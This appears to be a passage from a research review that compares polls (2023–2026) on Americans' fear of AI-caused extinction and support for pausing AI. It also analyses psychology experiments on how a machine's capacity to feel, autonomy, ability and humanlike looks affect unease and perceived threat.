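Rethink Priorities found that people's worry about AI depended more on whether they expected it to be harmful on balance than on whether they expected it to cause extinction. The researchers suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may dwell on job loss because they could adapt to it. They also acknowledge that a question about overall harm may cover more of the things people worry about.

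Another possible explanation is that some people have no settled view of extinction and make one up when a pollster asks. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, gives some support for this. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 25% both held this view and left AI out of their top two issues. So only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue, compared with 6% of all voters. People who firmly believed that AI would probably wipe out humanity would presumably name it more often.

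Voters can care about extinction from AI without naming AI as one of their top two issues. They may put the cost of living and health care first, or doubt that politicians could do anything about extinction. In Rethink Priorities' data, people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, so their answers must have reflected some real opinion.

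In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites these figures and presents it as a puzzle that people who fear extinction continue to use chatbots. This is less puzzling than it seems, because one person who gives up her chatbot loses a useful tool and has no noticeable effect on whether humanity survives.

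The 72% figure is more than three years old, and daily worry may have grown since. In Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of what Americans fear, AI made the top ten for the first time (Marketplace, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, 2026). The fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and the fear of it hurting the economy ranked seventh, and both are closer to everyday life than extinction is.

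### From 2023 to spring 2026

YouGov's extinction question is the best available measure of change between 2023 and 2026, because the same pollster gave respondents the same levels of concern to choose from. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April. Of these, 18% were very concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 27% were somewhat concerned. In April 2023, the figures were 18% and 28%. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so only a small change could have gone unnoticed.

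Americans did become more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected it to have negative effects on society rose from 35% in YouGov's poll of June 2023 to 45% in August 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 46% in spring 2026. The share who expected positive effects stayed at about 30%, so the increase came mainly from people who had been neutral or unsure. Fewer people expected AI to be bad for their own lives (31% in August 2025 and 28% in spring 2026). Concern about extinction stayed level, so if these polls are right, something else made people more pessimistic.

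The Yahoo News survey fits this pattern less well. Its 53% is 9 points higher than the share who told YouGov in April 2023 that extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. However, Yahoo News asked about AI destroying humanity, which respondents could take to include the collapse of civilisation with many survivors. Less than eight months later, *The Argument*'s poll found that only 27% thought extinction likely. Anyone who treated the two results as a trend would conclude that the fear had about halved while AI agents were spreading through large companies.

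### The polls of September 2026

Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. According to 72news.ru, 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

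"Moderate risk" is too vague to indicate much about probability. In March 2023, the median answer to Public First's numerical question was a 1% chance of extinction. Someone who gave that answer could fairly call a 1% chance of everyone dying a moderate risk, or even a significant one. The reported answers also skip from "very small" to "moderate", so anyone who thought the risk was small had to round up or down.

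The 37% who chose one of the two strongest answers are a better measure of serious alarm. But it's doubtful that all of the 17% of Americans who chose the top answer regard the end of humanity as almost certain. Some may have picked it to show that they were very worried.

About half of the Americans polled thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* points out, in discussing the 63%, that other people's belief in a danger is poor evidence that it exists.

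Public First asked the same questions in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany, for a combined sample of 12,407. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that more than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as did nearly two-thirds in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada. The British figure is far above the 36% of 2016, but the exact 2016 question is missing, so nobody can say how much of the difference is a change of opinion.

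A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

### Did fear rise in 2026?

Quinnipiac's 73% is 28 points higher than YouGov's 45% from the spring. The attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown came between the two polls, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion. But Quinnipiac's respondents only had to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov's question was about AI causing the end of the human race. About 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, compared with 18% of YouGov's who weren't sure. Leaving these people out of both polls cuts the gap to 20 points.

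In the 2023 polls that asked about concern or worry, the share of respondents who expressed it ranged from 46% to 76%. This 30-point range suggests how much results can differ between pollsters even when opinion has had little time to change. A 28-point gap between two differently worded questions in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of any rise.

Quinnipiac asked Americans in both March and September whether AI would do more good or harm in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March, so the summer's news evidently didn't alter these expectations. Fear of extinction could still have risen, but Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for its survival question.

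Combining polls from different pollsters shows the rough level of concern better than it shows change. Since 2023, whenever these American polls have asked about concern over extinction, rather than its likelihood, at least 45% of respondents have said they were concerned, so the concern is not limited to a fringe. To estimate how much opinion has changed, or when, we need answers to the same question from similar samples. Without those, it would help if several pollsters each repeated their own question and all found a shift in the same direction. YouGov's question from the spring is the obvious one to repeat.

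### Pausing, slowing down or stopping

Support for a pause also varies with the wording of the question. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov gave respondents a message in favour of the pause and found 69% support and 13% opposition. In a follow-up with different framings, support was between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed. It found 51% in support, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

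In Politico's September 2026 poll, Americans were asked to choose between two positions. 48% chose the position that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% chose the position that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Another 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

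Among people who took a side, 61% supported a pause, compared with 67% in Rethink Priorities' survey. This doesn't show that support fell, because the questions were too different: a six-month pause is a smaller request than one with no stated end. But the two polls also give no evidence that more Americans want a pause than in 2023.

At least 15% of Americans saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity but did not choose the pause (63% saw such a risk and 48% chose the pause). They may have doubted that a pause would work, or thought the benefits worth the risk. Some probably did not mean a large risk by "moderate".

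Opinion in the other five countries was similar. Support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%. Between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue. In several countries, more people were willing than unwilling to fall behind other nations if it meant developing AI more responsibly. To Pontiki describes the national figures for a pause correctly, but 72news.ru gives them as the shares of people who see the danger, which would make the public look less worried than it is.

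Many people choose a middle option when pollsters offer one. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll published on 18 September, likewise concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac also found 86% support for making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. These results agree with the AI Policy Institute's finding in June that most voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban. The 48% in Politico's poll therefore probably includes many people who would have chosen a slowdown if Public First had offered one.

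### October 2026

In early October, most Americans still thought AI was developing "too fast". Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said so to AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling partnership.

The nearest thing to a follow-up on extinction is an October poll that Ipsos carried out for ABC News and the Washington Post. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI. This figure is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73% or Politico's 63%, because "high risk" is a much stronger phrase than "somewhat concerned" or "moderate risk". A better comparison is with the 37% in Politico's poll who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain or saw a significant risk of it. The two results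 are close enough to suggest that serious alarm was about the same in October as in mid-September.

That is too short a time to show whether the alarm will last. The subject was also still in the news in October, since President Trump had met the heads of the AI companies at the White House in September.

Opinion on extinction may be starting to divide along party lines. In Politico's earlier poll, 43% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 34% of Trump voters chose one of the two strongest answers, a gap of 9 points. In that poll, 17% of each group thought the end of humanity almost certain. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk, a gap of 16 points. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and some of his supporters may have followed him. But party identification and past vote are different measures, and the margins of error for groups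 of this size are large enough to account for the wider gap.

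## Experiments that vary how much mind a machine has

When people tell a pollster that they dislike the idea of "sentient AI", it is hard to know which part of the idea bothers them, because the phrase may bring to mind feelings, plans, disobedience and a human face all at once. Experimenters can test these separately by writing descriptions that differ in one feature and randomly assigning each person to read one of them. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would allow, the description must be the cause.

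To compare results from different rating scales, psychologists often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Robots as allies and enemies

Earlier studies disagreed about whether people prefer robots with more mental ability or less. Dang and Liu (2021), in *Robots are friends as well as foes*, argued that this was because people feel both ways at once. They showed American and Chinese participants robots with either high or low mental abilities, and measured how much people saw robots as an "ally" and how much as an "enemy". Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, describe the robots with high mental abilities as able to feel, express themselves and plan actions.

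The robots with high mental abilities drew more ambivalent attitudes than the robots with low ones. Ambivalence is usually calculated as (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|, where *P* is the positive rating and *N* the negative one. Suppose Maria rates a simple robot 5 out of 7 as an ally and 2 as an enemy. Her score is 3.5 − 3, or 0.5. She then reads about a robot that can feel and plan, and rates it 4 as an ally and 4 as an enemy. Her score rises to 4 − 0, or 4, even though she thinks this robot is a worse ally than the simple one.

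This can happen because the index depends mostly on the weaker of the two attitudes. When liking (*P*) exceeds hostility (*N*), the formula simplifies to (3*N* − *P*)/2, so an extra point of hostility raises the score by 1.5, while an extra point of liking lowers it by 0.5. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that hope and fear both rose. Mind may have made Dang and Liu's robots seem both better allies and worse enemies, as the ambivalence account predicts. Or it may only have added some hostility to robots that people mostly liked. The average ally and enemy ratings for each kind of robot would show which happened.

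Researchers also have to calculate the index for each person before averaging, because averaging the ratings first can make a divided group look ambivalent even when nobody in it is. If half of a group rates a robot 7 as an ally and 1 as an enemy, and the other half does the reverse, both ratings average 4, and the index calculated from those averages is 4. But each person's own score is −2.

### Americans and Chinese

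Dang and Liu's American participants were more ambivalent about robots than their Chinese participants. The Americans didn't necessarily like robots less, because someone who sees robots purely as enemies isn't ambivalent. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier study in which Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots than Americans did. Both results could be right if Chinese opinion was more one-sided.

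The comparison between countries is also weaker evidence than the comparison between robots, because Dang and Liu could vary the robot but not participants' nationality. The two national samples may differ in age, education, experience of robots and habits of using rating scales. One proposed reason for cultural differences of this kind is that animist strands in East Asian religions make a machine with a mind seem less strange. If that were the explanation, the two countries should differ most over the robots with the most mind.

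### A robot that suggests the music

Stapels and Eyssel looked for a similar effect of autonomy and mostly failed to find one. They recruited 200 students at Bielefeld University in Germany, excluded 37 who failed attention checks, and had the remaining 163 read about VIVA, a social robot for the home. In one version, VIVA moved, identified people, recharged and played music on command. In the other, it did these things at its own discretion and suggested the music itself.

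The students then listed their positive and negative thoughts about living with VIVA, and the researchers used the number of each as *P* and *N*. Autonomy made no measurable difference to ambivalence, which averaged 2.12 for the less autonomous robot and 2.02 for the more autonomous one, on a scale from −5 to 10.

Stapels and Eyssel also asked the students directly how conflicted they felt, because people can hold opposing views without noticing any conflict. The averages were 3.96 and 4.27 out of 7 (*d* of about 0.27). The researchers report that this difference was statistically significant before they adjusted for how comfortable each student was with technology, but not after. However, if the two groups were about the same size, the averages and standard deviations in the paper imply that a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for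 significance. The test they report seems to cover autonomy and comfort with technology together.

Their null result is only weak evidence against Dang and Liu's finding. Students who read about the autonomous VIVA rated its autonomy at 4.55 out of 7, and the others rated it at 4.18, so the descriptions barely changed how autonomous the robot seemed. Both versions also stated that VIVA "has its own needs". Both groups were already quite ambivalent, which left less room for autonomy to increase their ambivalence.

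Of the 576 negative entries in the students' lists, 143 concerned privacy or data security and 81 concerned people losing their own autonomy, for example by depending on the robot. Only 22 concerned threats such as the "danger of becoming autonomous". Students who felt more conflicted were also less willing to have VIVA at home, and each extra point of felt conflict raised the odds of refusal by about 45%. *Ambivalence is Everywhere* (Wang, Yang and Niu, 2026) has since examined how a robot's degree of mind influences different types of ambivalence.

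### Feeling against planning

Dang and Liu's robots with more mind could both feel and plan, so their experiment can't show which ability mattered. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, had already separated the two. They wanted to explain the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that robots become more likeable as they look more human, until they look almost perfectly human and become unnerving. They suspected that a humanlike face disturbs people because it suggests the machine can feel.

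Their first experiment tested this with 120 people approached in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a 12-second film of Kaspar, a childlike robot, that showed either its face or only the wiring at the back. People who saw the face felt more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a scale from 1 to 5, a *d* of about 0.65). They also rated Kaspar as more able to feel pain and fear, but no more able to plan or control itself. The experimenters knew which film each person was watching, which could have influenced the answers.

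In the second experiment, which used no faces, another 45 people read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". One group read that it was like a normal computer "but much more powerful", a second that it could act independently, control itself and plan ahead, and a third that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The experimenters did not know who had read which description. In a third experiment, 44 people judged a man described as normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel.

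| Average unease, from 1 to 5 | Control | Planning changed | Feeling changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer (given the ability) | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man (lacking the ability) | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

The computer that could plan hardly bothered anyone, even though it acted on its own. The computer that could feel was more unsettling by between three and four standard deviations. Effects that large are very rare in psychology, and each group had about 15 people, so the exact figure isn't reliable, though the direction is easier to believe.

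The results for the man help explain why feeling matters. He had lost the ability to feel and the computer had gained it, and both made people uneasy. Gray and Wegner conclude that people are disturbed when something violates their basic expectation that humans feel and machines don't. On this account, a feeling computer is unsettling whether or not it could hurt anyone.

One of Gray and Wegner's own checks fits this explanation less well. They asked 28 other people how well words for feeling, such as "hunger", and words for agency, such as "self-control", describe typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher than computers on both kinds of word, and the gap was about the same for each, so the ratings don't show that people regard feeling as the thing machines lack most. Gray and Wegner reply that gut expectations differ from considered ratings, which is possible but hard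 to test.

*The uncanny of mind in a machine* (Appel et al., 2020) reports four online experiments that used descriptions of a new generation of robots. As in earlier work, people found robots with feelings eerier than robots that could plan. Unlike in earlier work, they also found robots that could plan eerier than robots presented as tools, so planning isn't always neutral. The effect was smaller when the robots worked in nursing, perhaps because people think a nurse ought to have feelings, or because any clear and helpful job is reassuring. The robot's gender didn't change the pattern.

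*Mind reading machines*, which summarizes this research, likewise concludes that people accept machines with feelings less readily than machines that think and plan. This could partly explain why Americans in the AIMS survey were as willing to ban sentient AI as smarter-than-human AI. But Gray and Wegner's participants reported only how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, and someone can find a machine with feelings creepy but still think it harmless.

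### Autonomous characters in virtual reality

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) kept the machine's appearance the same and changed only what people believed about it. They showed 92 participants the same recorded virtual reality scene, in which two digital characters had an emotional, sympathetic conversation. They told some participants that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did, and they presented the conversation as either scripted or spontaneous.

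Participants found the characters eeriest when they thought the characters were computer-controlled and acting autonomously. The characters' appearance never changed, so it can't explain this reaction. Inverse's *Researchers Discover an Uncanny Valley of the Mind* reports that Stein and Ohler mainly attributed the reaction to a threat to human distinctiveness, since many cultures treat emotion as a human privilege.

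The experiment may have varied apparent feeling as much as autonomy, because the characters were expressing sympathy. Any sympathy in a scripted sentence belongs to the writer, but a program that produces the sentence itself may seem to have feelings of its own. The result therefore may not show that autonomy itself disturbs people. A version in which the characters calmly discussed an unemotional topic, such as train timetables, would help separate the effects of autonomy and apparent feeling.

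### Robots that can disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, measured perceived threat instead of eeriness, which makes their experiment more like the polls. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots doing various tasks. The researchers presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to the rest as only able to follow commands.

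People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots considered robots in general a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to account statistically for the change in attitudes, and the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often the more important.

This seems to contradict Gray and Wegner, who found that people were almost as calm about an autonomous computer as about an ordinary one. But the studies measured different reactions, and people can see a threat to jobs without feeling creeped out. The machines also differed. Gray and Wegner described a computer that acted independently, without suggesting that it would ignore its owner, while Złotowski and colleagues described machines that could also disobey.

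VIVA was autonomous only in the first sense, and Stapels and Eyssel's students liked the autonomous version more, rating it 5.18 out of 7 for likeability, compared with 4.76 for the other version. The autonomous version also nodded back at its owner and said "Welcome home", so the students may have been responding to its politeness. Still, the result fits the idea that people object to machines that might overrule them but don't much mind machines that take the initiative in helping.

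### Moving the line between people and machines

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports three experiments, with 920 people in total, that measured, among other things, how people see their own species. In the first, 240 users of the survey platform Credamo were in one of three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot (a Chinese chatbot) had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and the third read nothing. They then rated whether abilities such as planning, communication and thought were more essential to humans or to robots. On a scale where 7 meant more essential to humans, those who had read about high agency gave an average rating of 4.65, and those who had read about low agency gave 5.20 (*d* = 0.59).

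People who learned that machines could think and plan put less weight on these abilities as human traits, which threat theory predicts.

In the second experiment, with 350 people, participants who read about high agency saw a greater threat to human distinctiveness, with an average rating of 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.09 (*d* = 0.84). Their ratings of how essential feeling is to humanity didn't change. People still reserve feeling for themselves, which may be why a computer that can feel bothers them so much. The third experiment manipulated the sense of threat directly, and its results also supported threat as the reason for the retreat.

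"Threat" is a strong word for what this scale measured. One of its three statements was that the development of robots "blurs the boundaries between humans and machines", which a robotics enthusiast could agree with without feeling threatened. The texts also varied the machine, a chatbot or a vacuum cleaner, along with its level of agency. These machines differ in breadth and in command of language, and either difference could have made the boundary seem thinner.

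### Human looks and superhuman ability

Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked what happens when robots outperform people, and whether it matters how human the robots look. They showed 311 Americans, recruited on Mechanical Turk, a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with one of two robots. One was Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that copies its engineer's appearance, and the other was NAO, a humanoid robot that nobody would mistake for a person. Half of each group learned that the new robots could beat humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the other half learned only that the robots could do these things.

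| Robot and description | Threat to jobs, resources and safety (1–7) | Threat to human identity (1–7) | Support for robotics research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Superior ability made the android more threatening, with a *d* of about 0.4 for both kinds of threat, and reduced support for robotics research. People found a humanoid that could outperform them slightly less threatening than one presented without that comparison, and were slightly more willing to fund research on it, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers had expected ability to have an effect regardless of the type of robot, but they found no such effect.

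This challenges the simplest version of threat theory, in which realistic threat rises with ability. A robot that wins at chess and lifts more weight should then endanger jobs whatever its face looks like. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people see a less humanlike robot as functional and therefore assume that it is under human control. If so, looks matter partly because people use them to judge control. But participants who were given no comparison with humans may have assumed that the robots were better anyway, which would weaken the test. The researchers also used only one robot of each type, and the two may differ in other ways, such as how friendly they seem.

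Human looks are also linked with dislike outside the laboratory. In his doctoral dissertation, Ratajczyk analysed more than 220,000 YouTube comments about robots and found that more humanlike robots attracted more negative sentiment. This can't establish that human looks caused the dislike, because people choose which videos to watch and comment on.

### Creepy or dangerous

Which feature seems most important depends on whether researchers measured unease or threat. A machine's capacity to feel had the clearest effect on unease, and different teams found this in several experiments. Autonomy affected perceived threat if it included the power to disobey, and superior ability affected it if the robot also looked human. The evidence about threat is thinner because each of those findings rests mainly on a single experiment.

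Nobody can rank the four features from these studies, because no two teams used the same combination of machine, description and scale. The results also don't show that people consider a machine's ability to feel harmless, since Gray and Wegner didn't ask about danger and Złotowski and colleagues didn't vary feeling. To find out whether people think a sentient machine is dangerous or only disturbing, a researcher would have to vary feeling and obedience separately and ask the same people about both unease and harm.

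Even the threat scales don't measure how likely or how severe people think the harm would be. The closest item is a statement in Yogeeswaran and colleagues' questionnaire that, in the long run, "robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing." A person who agrees could be thinking of a one-in-ten chance of a factory accident or a one-in-a-million chance of a massacre. These results therefore can't explain a poll in which a third of people call human extinction likely.

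### From home robots to superintelligence

The participants were mostly people who were easy to recruit, such as students, commuters and paid survey-takers. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't make the participants typical of the public. Students may be more relaxed about technology than pensioners, for instance, and how much mind a machine has could matter more or less to people who never volunteer for studies. Most participants also reacted to a few sentences or a short film, minutes after first hearing of the machine. This is reasonable for capturing first impressions, but opinions formed over months of news may differ.

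The machines used in these experiments are a bigger obstacle. Most were robots, and a robot's body can make people think of being hit or replaced by it, while a superintelligence might have no body. The android that beats people at chess and tennis is the closest to superhuman AI, but it wins at only four kinds of task, and a superintelligence would outperform everyone at almost everything. The comparison of chatbots with a vacuum cleaner is the closest to comparing general with narrow AI, though neither text described AGI. An experiment that directly compared narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence would need to give all three the same purpose and degree of obedience, so that only breadth and ability changed.

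Responses to the Delta-Cray supercomputer hint at how people might react to ability alone. In the control condition, it was described as "much more powerful" than a normal computer, and the average unease was 1.22, where 1 meant none at all. But people probably took "powerful" to mean fast. They might have responded differently to a computer that could outthink them and decide what to do.

These findings are also limited by their age. Gray and Wegner published theirs in 2012, when few people had talked with a computer, let alone one that apologised or claimed to be pleased. If machines with feelings unsettle people because they are unexpected, ten years of increasingly chatty software should have reduced the effect. But better imitations of feeling could have made it stronger if people are unsettled because machines are taking over the last thing that seems distinctively human.

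## Experiments and rankings that set distant dangers beside present ones

The robot experiments varied the machine that people judged. Other researchers have studied views of AI in general and varied what people read about its dangers. Some wanted to settle an argument over whether campaigners and journalists do harm by talking about extinction.

### Does one fear crowd out another?

The distraction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm narrow AI already does, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) trace the claim to critics including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who wrote in *Scientific American* in 2023, and to a *Nature* editorial the same year.

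The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms starts with limited attention. Newspapers have limited space on their front pages, and lawmakers who spend an afternoon on a machine nobody has built can't spend it on people whose welfare payments a faulty program has just stopped. Almost any other harm also looks small beside extinction. Critics add that the subject suits technology companies, which would presumably rather discuss a hypothetical future product than the faults of the current one. The press may also give extinction more room than experts would. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that researchers' worries gave "a very different picture" of expert debate from the headlines.

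The rival view is that concerns about present and distant dangers rise together. If people judge AI by their overall feeling about it, as the affect heuristic suggests, a warning about extinction should make hiring software seem worse too. People could also reason that a company that can't stop its chatbot from inventing court cases probably couldn't control a superintelligence.

Some people do weigh the risk of extinction from AI against other priorities. In 2023, 26% of Americans disagreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that their most common reason, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other priorities were more important. But they often named climate change, which doesn't support the claim that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms.

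### Headlines about catastrophe, present harm and benefit

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Each sample was balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject matter but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be, though not every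 study used every measure.

The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, corrected for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four would pass the usual 5% cutoff even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
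|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
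| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more possible. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive. The exception is the drop in impact in May, which is what one would expect if bias looks trivial next to extinction. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so it was worth testing again, but it did not reappear in June. The two results average to a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which is tiny and may not be real.

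So the distraction claim does not hold for what individual readers believe. The rival view has slightly more support. On the five-point scale, the effect on ratings of present harms was about half to two-thirds as large as the effect on ratings of catastrophe, but it was clearly distinguishable from chance only in February.

But the claim concerns the choices of editors and legislators as well as readers' beliefs. Participants in this experiment could read a headline about extinction without giving up one about bias, while an editor with one front page has to choose. They could also rate every risk as serious, which a legislature with limited time can't do. Hoes and Gilardi show that an alarming article doesn't make its readers complacent about present harms, but finding out whether it displaces a better article would require studying newsrooms and parliaments.

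Every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and rated those harms as more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks, which is slightly stronger than the ratings support. Present harms are bound to seem more likely within ten years because many have already happened, and even someone terrified of superintelligence could rate them that way. Respondents also gave the two kinds of risk about the same rating for impact. Taken literally, that would make biased software about as serious as a catastrophe for humanity, so people were probably again not answering questions about the end of the world literally.

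### Superintelligence in 13th place

Surveys can compare worries more directly by asking about many of them in the same words. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports one such study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns about AI, in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

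Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, and the use of AI by authoritarian governments third. These three stood clearly above the bottom 12. Job losses came fourth, concentration of power fifth, autonomous weapons sixth, and handing more and more control to AI seventh. Superintelligence was 13th, ahead of low-quality AI content, relationships with AI, and AI suffering.

The order doesn't fit very well with the idea that people rank present dangers above distant ones. Bias and discrimination, the standard example of a present harm, came tenth, and the order in the middle of the list is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Low-quality content and AI relationships already exist but ranked below superintelligence. The top three dangers all involve somebody using AI against other people.

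The wording may also have lowered superintelligence's ranking by a few places. Its definition began "The hypothetical scenario in which", while the definition of job losses simply described machines replacing workers. But about half the participants read a longer description of each concern, and the one for superintelligence ended with "the end of all life on earth".

The 203 people who read the longer descriptions gave ratings 0.14 points higher on average than the 200 who read only a one-sentence definition, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information "made no difference", which is too strong for a sample this size. The median person's average rating was 2.63, and three-quarters of people averaged above 2, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 and a margin of error of about 0.18 points either way. The true effect could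 therefore be zero or 0.3 points. Three-quarters of the participants also claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so many of them may have learned little from the descriptions.

Other evidence points the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes giving AI experts readings on AI safety. They became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. In a March 2024 experiment, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, had Americans read that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates didn't make people significantly more alarmed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. If a 34-year difference barely matters for jobs, distance in time may not be the main reason superintelligence ranks low.

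AI suffering was the only concern with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned"), far below the rest. Travis M. suggests that people may think it improbable, especially as no famous executives are warning about it, or may not believe that a machine's pain would matter morally. The first explanation seems the better guess, because most participants in the AIMS survey objected to damaging a sentient AI but few thought that any existed yet. AI suffering is also the only item on the list in which the machine is the victim. Its last place is a reason to doubt that compassion explains the support for banning sentient AI, but it doesn't show whether people would be afraid of such a machine.

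### One worry or sixteen

People who were more concerned about any one of the 16 items tended to be more concerned about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. In a factor analysis, which is used to look for a few underlying tendencies that could explain many answers, one dominant factor accounted for about half of the variance.

Travis M. presents these as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern about AI, but they are nearly the same piece. If 16 questions all correlate with one another at 0.48, the share of variance that a single factor captures is

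(1 + 15 × 0.48)/16 = 0.51

Another American survey provides a more independent check. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combines eight concerns, such as a robot recommending cancer treatment and AI-generated scam calls, into a scale with an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, and 0.87 on eight questions implies an average correlation of about 0.46. That is close to 0.48, even though this list seems to consist mostly of everyday uses.

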